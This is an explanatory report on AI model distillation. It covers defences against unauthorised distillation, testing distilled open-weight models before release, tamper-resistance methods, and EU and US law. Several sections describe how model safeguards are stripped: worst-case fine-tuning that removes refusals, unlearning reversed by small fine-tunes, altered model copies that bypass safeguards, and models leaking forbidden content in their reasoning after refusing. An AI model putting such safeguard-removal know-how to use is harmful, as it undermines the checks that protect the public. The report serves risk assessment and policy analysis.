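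Outputs also spread after the developer delivers them. Customers publish them, hobbyists turn them into training sets, and resellers save and sell their users' conversations with American models. A developer can slow the supply by closing accounts, but it can't withdraw text that other people already have.

A developer cannot protect an open-weight model from distillation, because anyone who downloads it can generate unlimited answers in private, see every token's probability and read all the reasoning, and the developer has no account to close. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a permissive licence. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, distilling that model would normally be authorised.

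Defences against distillation have a limited effect on misuse, because an open-weight teacher is good enough for small projects and most criminals would download a finished model. Protecting the best closed models mainly slows companies that want to match them. It reduces misuse only if those companies would otherwise have released a model more dangerous than those already freely available.

### The cost to research and competition

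Independent researchers can look like distillers. Someone testing a model's coding or safety may send thousands of similar questions about one skill, often from a university account that now faces stricter checks. If the company silently altered the answers, the researcher would unknowingly publish a wrong result. People who study whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behaviour also need the full reasoning trace, which companies hide. A company could exempt verified researchers, but it would then choose who may examine its product.

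The defences also protect companies from competition. If the defences delay rivals who would otherwise push prices down, customers will pay more for longer, even when those rivals have used only ordinary answers that they paid for. The companies can argue that they would have less reason to fund new models if others could copy them immediately.

According to 许, Anthropic says its defences cost it money because it has turned away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. That is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously, though a company might also accept the loss to protect a larger market. Anthropic wants other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. If they all did, and shared their lists of suspected distillers, a researcher whom one company wrongly flagged might have only open-weight models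 left to study.

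## What can be tested and changed before a distilled model's weights are released?

Before releasing a distilled model's weights, a developer can measure how dangerous the model would be if someone retrained it for misuse, and compare it with models people can already download. The developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. The best results so far come from removing that knowledge from the data before pretraining, but they are limited to facts about biology. There is little evidence that this would work for coding, where harmful and useful skills largely overlap.

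### Why the teacher's safety report isn't enough

According to Amazon's model card, Nova Premier is offered partly as a teacher that customers can use to make their own versions of three smaller Nova models. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, tested the teacher for risks that include help with weapons and cyberattacks. Their results can't cover a customer's student model, because its skills depend on training questions the customer chooses. Amazon also tests smaller models directly, as Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

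A student usually has less general skill than its teacher, so the teacher's report may overstate the student's danger. But the report may also understate it, because students often refuse fewer harmful requests than their teachers and can be better at specific tasks. VulnLLM-R, for example, identified software flaws better than either of its teachers. If the teacher is a hosted model, its report may also reflect the effect of filters that people who download the student don't have to install.

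In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed guidance on testing open-weight models. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and has a commercial interest in rules that allow open release. They want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tool use or form of release. Distilling a hosted teacher into an open-weight student can change all five.

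### Testing the model at its most dangerous

Testers first assess the student model as it stands, with the tools it would have in practice, such as a browser or a program that runs code. They should read its reasoning as well as its answers. The cloud company Ubicloud found that open-weight models sometimes refused in their answers but included the forbidden content in their reasoning.

The developer then tries worst-case fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the student to stop refusing and to get better at the dangerous task. This matters even for users who could never do it themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that such tests take a lot of computing, which makes it hard to check the thousands of models derived from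 popular releases.

A failed attempt in these tests shows only that one team failed, so Tse and colleagues are too generous when they say the tests give a tighter upper bound on what someone could get out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) more cautiously describes its own attacks as a lower bound on the worst case.

Next, the developer subtracts the best score that any already downloadable model gets on the same dangerous task from the new model's score. The difference is what the new release adds. This is the earlier uplift calculation, with test scores in place of chances of success. All the models compared need the same worst-case fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss this way but not rival open models, so its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

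Finally, the developer decides whether to release the weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone (release the weights), a yellow zone (restrict or stage the release) and a red zone (suspend it). They set the boundaries by a "holistic judgment" of who could obtain the model, where they would use it, what it could do and how well society could cope. They also recommend lighter testing for models well behind the closed frontier. For a specialist model, the developer should apply that rule to each skill separately, because a small model can be far behind in general and still lead in one narrow task.

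### A small coding specialist

Suppose a company has distilled a 14-billion-parameter coding model that runs on one gaming graphics card. The company tests this student model on 200 private tasks, each of which requires finding a software flaw and showing that an attacker could exploit it. The student solves 22% as built and 34% after worst-case fine-tuning. The company will release the weights if the student adds fewer than 5 percentage points to what is already available. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

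| Baseline | Baseline's score | Student adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's previous model, fine-tuned the same way | 20% | +14 | Hold |
| Best hosted model, with its safeguards on | 12% | +22 | Hold |
| Best downloadable model for one gaming card, as published | 24% | +10 | Hold |
| The same model, fine-tuned the same way | 31% | +3 | Release |
| Best downloadable model of any size, fine-tuned the same way | 52% | −18 | Release |

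The student should be compared with the most helpful model an attacker can already use, whichever company made it. The company's previous model is therefore a poor baseline, and so is the hosted model if a downloadable model gives more help. If the student is fine-tuned for the test, the rival model should be too. Otherwise the comparison mixes up what the student adds with what the fine-tuning adds.

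The last two rows are both reasonable, but they apply to different attackers. A criminal group that can rent eight data-centre chips already has access to a much better model than this student. Someone with only a gaming computer doesn't, so the company should use the +3. In general, it should work out the margin for each kind of attacker and base its decision on the largest.

With 200 tasks and the two scores treated as independent, even that 3-point margin has an uncertainty of about 9 points either way, so the student might add as much as 12 points. The company would need roughly 1,900 tasks to tell a 3-point difference from zero. Expert-written security tasks are expensive, and a small developer may not be able to afford that many.

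Real benchmark results depend just as much on the comparison, so a developer could report a gain or a loss for the same model by choosing a different rival or test. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight coding model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that on DeepSWE, a public test of programming agents, Ergo scored 3.7 points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro but 15.1 above Mistral Large 4. On Amazon's private software-engineering test, Ergo led K3.1 Pro by 6.8 points and trailed the closed Claude Opus 5.5 by 19.9. These tests measure ordinary programming, so they don't show what Ergo adds for an attacker.

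### Risk that rises by small steps

Comparing each model only with the best one already available has a serious flaw, because small gains can add up. If ten successive releases each add 3 points, every one passes the company's 5-point rule, yet the best downloadable score rises from 31% to 61%. Each release also raises the baseline that developers can use to justify the next. Tse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

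A developer could instead measure every release against the models available on a fixed date. With a total limit of 10 points, the fourth release in the example would fail because it would bring the total to 12. But if other companies have already published equally capable models, holding back the fourth release protects nobody and deprives honest users of a useful tool.

A developer can use the current baseline to judge whether its release makes matters worse, and anyone can use the fixed baseline to judge whether downloadable models as a group have become too dangerous. A single company can avoid making matters worse, but it can do little about the overall danger unless its competitors hold back too. An absolute limit, such as the red zone, is still useful for whichever company would be first to cross it.

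### Removing material before pretraining

Deleting dangerous material before pretraining is attractive because the model then has no dangerous knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of those common in papers on dangerous biology. The strict version of the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier, for part of the training, to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

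The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They scored no better than chance on one version of a biology test used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 305 million tokens of the filtered-out subject over 10,000 steps, and they still resisted learning it far better than models with protections added after pretraining.

That is a large improvement on earlier defences, but the attack took only 17 hours on two GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour used in earlier examples, that would cost about $70, or somewhat more on these newer chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can start such training can easily continue it, and they expect good training data to be the real obstacle. The dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Distillation could lower that barrier because it produces training data cheaply.

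Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the relevant passage. This matters for agents that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the passage without a model.

Coding is a harder case for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm. Skill at attacking software seems to lie somewhere in between. A filter could remove write-ups of particular attack techniques, but a model would still learn from ordinary code how programs fail. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives coding as an example of the trade-off, because it is commercially valuable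 and also useful for cyberattacks.

The maker of a small student model usually can't filter the pretraining data, because someone else has already trained the base model. The maker can only choose a base model whose developer filtered the data.

### Filtering the distillation data

The maker controls the examples that the student learns from, so a company building a coding specialist could drop every trajectory in which the teacher attacks a program. This takes little work but is probably weak protection. The base model may already know a lot about attacks, and a student can pick up some dangerous skill from permitted answers alone, as in the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

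Lee and colleagues used a more thorough method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They applied unlearning to a model, added random noise to the weights of a copy of it, and then distilled the unlearned model into the noisy copy. Adding more noise removes the unwanted ability more thoroughly, but the distillation then takes more compute.

At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The saving is modest for a small developer, who would still need most of the computing required for pretraining. A large laboratory already planning to distil its own model would need less additional computing.

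### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods start with a finished model. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that dangerous text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while the activity produced by harmless text stays the same. The model then handles the dangerous subject badly, even when someone supplies the relevant passage. Filtering alone doesn't provide this protection, and O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining the two methods.

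Used on its own, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect in the same experiments when the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a customer could undo it by accident. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning methods of this general kind. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models deliberately false biology, but this often raised their scores on the dangerous subject.

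### Modules that a developer can remove

A developer may want to keep a dangerous skill for trusted customers and leave it out of the public weights. Filtering would require two separately trained models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, propose putting each sensitive subject into a removable part of a single model. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, and its output is

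$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where *h* is the signal entering the layer, *E* is the calculation that the core or a module performs on it, and *m* is 1 for a module that is on and 0 for one that is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and always learns from them, while the core learns from them only part of the time. On general text, the core learns as usual, and a random module is sometimes on so that the core gets used to working with or without it. To publish a version without virology, the developer deletes that module.

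Roland and colleagues tested deleting modules to remove a model's knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the separation became cleaner as models grew. One training run produced five versions that would otherwise have needed a run each.

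When half of the training data had no labels, the method removed a subject more effectively than filtering did. Without its module, the model predicted text on that subject only as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs most of what the model learns from the unlabelled papers.

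The evidence is still thin for a coding model. Roland and colleagues used academic papers as their cybersecurity material and measured how well models predict text, not whether the models can carry out cyberattacks. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that fully separating a dangerous skill from a useful one may be impossible when the two overlap heavily.

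| Protection | Largest model tested | Further training on the removed subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | Mostly held |
| Distilling into a noised copy | 0.5 billion | Up to 500 steps | Held much better than ordinary unlearning |
| Removable modules | 5 billion | 0.5 million tokens | Held about as well as filtering |
| Circuit breaking alone | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Failed |

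The modules were tested against about 600 times less retraining than the filtered models, so the table doesn't show that the two methods are equally strong. Enough further training on the missing subject would probably defeat any of these protections, and O'Brien and colleagues broke every defence they tested by combining such training with supplied reference text.

### Ways to release a model

| Option | What the developer still controls | Can it withdraw the model? |
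|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Filters, monitoring and accounts | Yes |
| Download for approved users | Who gets the first copies | Not after a leak |
| Staged release | When each group gets access | Only before the weights are public |
| Public weights with a restricted licence | Legal terms | No |
| Public weights with a permissive licence | Almost nothing | No |

Hosted access keeps the most safeguards in place, but users can't work offline, keep their data entirely to themselves or study the weights. These limits also affect defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial hosts blocked its investigation of a break-in.

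Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026 because of the model's dual-use capabilities, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access through its servers, and released the weights after the safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to fix software flaws that the model can find, and gives the developer a chance to halt the release. It offers no protection once the weights are out, so it helps most when the danger is temporary, such as a backlog of old software flaws.

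The company in the example could host its coding specialist while it wrote more test tasks. If the margin stayed near 3 points, it could then publish the weights. If the margin turned out to be 12 points, it would still control the model.

Restricted licences are much weaker. Ergo's licence forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards, but KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reported one day after the release that altered versions were circulating on Hugging Face. The licence does bind companies that obey contracts. For example, a firm that hosts Ergo for others needs a separate agreement once its total revenue reaches $20 million a year. But the licence doesn't restrict distillation, because it has no rule about training other models on Ergo's outputs.

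*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an older example, the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models despite a ban in Meta's licence. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. A licence can therefore support a lawsuit against a known company, but it does little to stop an anonymous criminal.

### What developers publish about their tests

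Published testing is uneven. OpenAI reported worst-case fine-tuning for gpt-oss before releasing it. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it tests its Nova models at their maximal capability against set danger thresholds before deployment, but that statement doesn't cover Ergo. Amazon says in Ergo's use policy that it has not tested the model for uses that European law classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, which is a separate issue from whether Ergo could help an attacker.

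The British and American security tests of Kimi K3 covered the model as Moonshot hosted it and didn't include worst-case fine-tuning, so they don't show what the model could do if someone modified its weights.

Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Mistral had published a way to moderate users' inputs but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. That was more than a year before Mistral Large 4, so it doesn't show how Mistral tested the newer model. Özcan and colleagues also criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models of the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They note that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

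## Do existing laws cover distilled models?

Existing laws mostly do not cover small distilled models. The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York reserve their strictest duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation, and a small model distilled from a frontier model falls well below every threshold. American export rules exempt software that its developer has published. Distilling a model is not itself illegal, but doing so against the owner's terms can be a breach of contract, and some methods that copiers use may break other laws.

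### Why laws count computation

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers like it because a company can estimate its computation before training starts and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, however, call computation an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

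Distillation makes total training compute a worse proxy for a model's capabilities. In the earlier worked example, a company turned a 32-billion-parameter base model into a coding specialist with 2.5 × 10²¹ operations of extra training, which raised the model's total by less than 0.1%. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student became far better at competition mathematics with even less extra compute. Either change would make almost no difference under a law based only on total compute.

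A rule that also counted the computation used to train the teacher would cover far too many models. It would attribute all the computation Google used for Gemini to the s1 model, because s1 was trained on 1,000 examples from Gemini.

### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Its provider, the company legally responsible for it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Its provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

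The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The EU delayed some other parts of the Act that July. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes that delay as covering "high-risk" AI systems, which are a separate category.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the guidelines count roughly this much computation for a distilled model:

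$$C_{\text{EU}} = \underbrace{6N_S D_0}_{\text{base model}} + \underbrace{6N_S D\,e}_{\text{student training}} + \underbrace{2N_T D_{\text{all}}}_{\text{teacher's private answers}}$$

The symbols are the same as in the earlier cost formula, except that *D*_all includes the answers the trainer threw away. If a company generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count all 100. It can leave out publicly available answers, because a trainer may be unable to tell them from other public text. It can also leave out the computation used to train the teacher, which is usually by far the largest amount.

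Synthetic data therefore counts, but it rarely matters. Suppose the teacher in the worked example uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Its 6.4 billion tokens of answers add about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, and the student's total stays at 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold. The teacher would have to write another 33 trillion tokens to push the student over. (A customer of a closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters the teacher uses, so it would have to guess this part of the sum.)

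The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so it could designate an unusually strong student. But this power covers only general-purpose models, and the guidelines exclude a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, however much computation it took to train. A student that could only find software flaws might fall outside these rules altogether. Most models specialized for coding start from a general model and keep much of its range, so they would probably still count as general-purpose.

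### Who answers for a modified model?

A company that distils a teacher's answers into someone else's base model is modifying that model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the resulting model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

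In the worked example, a third of the original model's training compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, some 470 times what the student's training took. The company trained the student on 12.8 billion tokens and would have needed about 6 trillion to reach that amount. If it can't find out or estimate the base model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a base model without systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²² operations, and the student's training still falls short by a factor of 13. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the test.

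The one-third indicator is a poor guide to danger, because someone can remove a model's refusals with very little training. The guidelines allow some flexibility in such cases, since they call the figure "indicative" and ask for a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says developers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

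When a company distils its own model, the student may legally count as the same model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, and cites distillation and quantisation as examples of why the boundaries between models are hard to draw. On this reading, the small models that Mistral made by pruning and distilling a larger one are still legally the larger model. Had the original been above the 10²⁵ threshold, the resulting duties would also have applied to the small versions. Google trained the smallest Gemma 2 from scratch on a larger model's probabilities, so that student had its own pretraining run and would arguably count as a new model. Developers could therefore have different legal duties for two equally capable students, depending on how they made them.

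### Open weights in the EU

Releasing a model openly removes some duties. The provider doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU doesn't need a representative there. Providers of open models still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk.

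To qualify, a model's licence must let people use, modify and redistribute it freely, without charging them or limiting its use to research, so publishing the weights isn't enough. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions, but it can't require larger users to buy a separate licence. Amazon's Ergo would probably not qualify because of its extra terms for large hosting firms.

The EU AI Act doesn't generally forbid publishing model weights. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the provider must assess and reduce the risks before publishing them, which would include the risk that publication makes safeguards easy to remove.

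### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

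The count includes the original training run and any later training the developer does on an earlier model. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights would therefore seem to have to count the computation used to produce them, while someone who trains on the same model's answers doesn't have to count any of it. The text doesn't mention computation spent on synthetic data.

Even a very large open-weight model can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token. By the usual rule of thumb, its training would reach 10²⁵ operations after 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after 160 trillion. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used a similar number for K3, the model is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶, unless its reinforcement learning took a very large amount of computation.

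California's legislature anticipated this gap, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need additional legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

New York came closer to covering distillation. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if distilling them used more than $5 million of computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

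The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it removed distillation from the definition of a frontier model, and the amending bill, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, confirms this. The bill repeals the original article and defines a frontier model only by the 10²⁶ threshold, in almost the same words as California's law. Some older summaries are now wrong, including a January National Law Review alert that predicted the distillation clause would remain. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

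The original clause would have missed most of the students in this debate anyway. It defined distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model trains a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialists that were not always larger than itself, and on-policy distillation may not count as supervised learning. The $5 million minimum was also far above what a small specialist costs:

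| Rule | What it counts | Worked example | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | Base model, student training and private teacher answers | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Over 10²⁵ |
| EU, becoming a provider by modifying | Student training | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Over 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| California SB 53 | Base model and later training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Over 10²⁶ |
| New York, as amended | Base model and later training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Over 10²⁶ |
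| New York, original distillation clause | Cost of the distillation | At most $93,000 | Over $5 million |

California's law and New York's amended law require developers to disclose and report information, but they would not have stopped a covered developer from publishing a model. New York's original text prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment also removed that ban.

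### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. That puts them below California's threshold. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so distillation is not the only reason compute thresholds miss capable models.

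The strongest models may still exceed the compute threshold. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. According to the same discussion, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it does not omit computation from that later stage.

The disclosure shows another gap in New York's original clause, which covered student models only if their teacher was a frontier model. The clause would not have covered a student whose teacher was a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however much the distillation cost.

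Anthropic supported SB 53 with its 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check this belief because the other companies keep their figures secret. The lower threshold would cover more frontier models, probably including K3, but the student model in the worked example would still fall below it.

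McCandlish also says July's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they rely on the threshold. That is probably only part of the explanation. SB 53 requires reports of incidents that involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposed one company's data might not have qualified even if the model had met the threshold.

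### Thresholds based on capability

McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. EU law partly does this. It defines "high-impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can add benchmarks to the computation test. But the bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, so a student model could look less and less like a high-impact model while keeping the same dangerous skill.

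A fixed test of a particular skill, such as building working exploits, would identify a student model with that skill however little its developer spent on training. But nobody knows the score until the model exists, and the score depends on how hard the testers try. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can find out before training if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. Computation does well on the first criterion but only fairly well on the second, as Anthropic's surprise disclosure showed.

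Another proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is for laboratories to set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on pretraining loss would not work for most distilled specialists either, because a student that learns from a teacher's trajectories after pretraining has the same pretraining loss as its base model.

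### What export rules control

The Export Administration Regulations govern which goods, software and technology can leave the United States or reach foreign nationals. They exclude software that its maker has distributed widely, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. This exclusion would probably cover a distilled model's weights if an American company published them.

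The Biden administration planned to control the export of some unpublished model weights. Its framework explicitly targeted only closed models, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds that the government isn't enforcing the control on weights, and that open-weight models weren't covered because nobody can contain them after publication.

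On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, wherever they were, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The stated concern was a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

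The legal basis was weak. The letter covered all foreign nationals, but the rule it cited was about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. The letter also relied on the assumption that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if the technology is actually "released", and the department had said in 2016 that potential access isn't enough. People who send Fable questions can see its answers but not its weights.

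The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers could amount to releasing the technology if a foreign laboratory can use distillation to rebuild much of the model from them. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. The comparison seems fair, but distillation copies what a model can do without recovering its design, so a court could treat it differently.

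Another theory is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and those items could include tools for cyberattacks. This theory might justify blocking particular answers, but it is a weak basis for banning the whole model.

The restrictions ended within three weeks. The administration first let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, then agreed to lift the remaining restrictions, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July. The government had not settled whether access to a model is an export, so it could try to restrict access on the same grounds again.

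Even a valid directive of this kind would have done little about open-weight student models. It could have stopped people from collecting new answers, but not from training on answers they already had. The day after Commerce sent the letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, and anyone could download it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

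President Trump issued a separate executive order on testing on 2 June 2026. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it sets up a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models' cybersecurity risks before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. The order therefore places no duty on the developer of a distilled model.

### Is it legal to train on another model's answers?

Distilling a model is legal with the owner's permission. Without permission, its legality under American law depends mostly on what the distiller agreed to and how it obtained the model's answers.

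Contract law gives the teacher model's owner its clearest claim. A customer who trains a rival model against the owner's terms can lose its account and face a lawsuit. But a contract binds only the people who accepted it, and someone who downloads a public collection of Claude's answers may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Winning damages from a company in China would also be difficult. A distiller could also argue that federal copyright law overrides terms that restrict the use of text the company doesn't own. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California accepted a similar argument about copying public posts from a social network.

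Copyright does little to help the developer. American law requires a copyrighted work to have a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Code that Claude writes with little human input probably has no copyright for Anthropic to enforce. If an answer reproduces a programmer's existing code, that programmer, not Anthropic, may have a claim.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids getting that information by improper means, such as theft or deception, but expressly allows reverse engineering. Ordinary answers that a company sells to customers are hard to call secret. Hidden reasoning is easier to call secret, so Anthropic would have a stronger case over the reasoning it says Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered. The scale of collection can also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020),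 a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy huge numbers of insurance quotes could be improper even though each quote was public.

The main American law against computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see information doesn't break the relevant part of the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who secretly trains a student model on the outputs is therefore probably not committing a computer crime. Someone who returns after a ban has a weaker defence. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that Power Ventures had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Using fake identities or stolen payment cards can also break ordinary fraud laws, which would make the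 reseller with 20,000 fraudulent accounts easier to pursue in court than a customer using its real name.

These laws protect the owner of the teacher model, and none of them depends on how dangerous the student model is. A criminal who distils a permissively licensed model such as GLM-5.2 into an attack tool may break no law until they use the tool or help someone else use it.

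## Should governments restrict distillation, open release or neither?

Restricting distillation or open release would do almost nothing about misuse by people who already have a model's weights. Such rules apply to the companies that make, publish or host models, so they don't stop downloaded copies from working. Of the main proposals, only better defence helps much against copies already in circulation. Compulsory testing could prevent the release of more dangerous models if it covers small specialised models and someone can block those that fail. Penalties for unauthorised distillation mainly address a different problem, the copying of American companies' models by foreign companies.

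### What are the restrictions for?

Some supporters of restrictions want to protect American companies' investment. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, fears that foreign rivals will stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies and "distill and steal" for 5 to 10% of what those companies spend, as Johnson reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Others want to keep China behind in AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, says in the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* that he wants to "keep our advantage over our adversary". Still others worry mostly about misuse by criminals and terrorists of any nationality.

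A measure can serve one of these aims without serving the others. If a Chinese company copies Claude and sells the result from its own servers, Anthropic loses customers and the Chinese army may gain a better model, but criminals gain little beyond another hosted service. If an American company distils its own model and publishes a student that is good at breaking into computers, criminals gain a great deal even though nobody has stolen anything.

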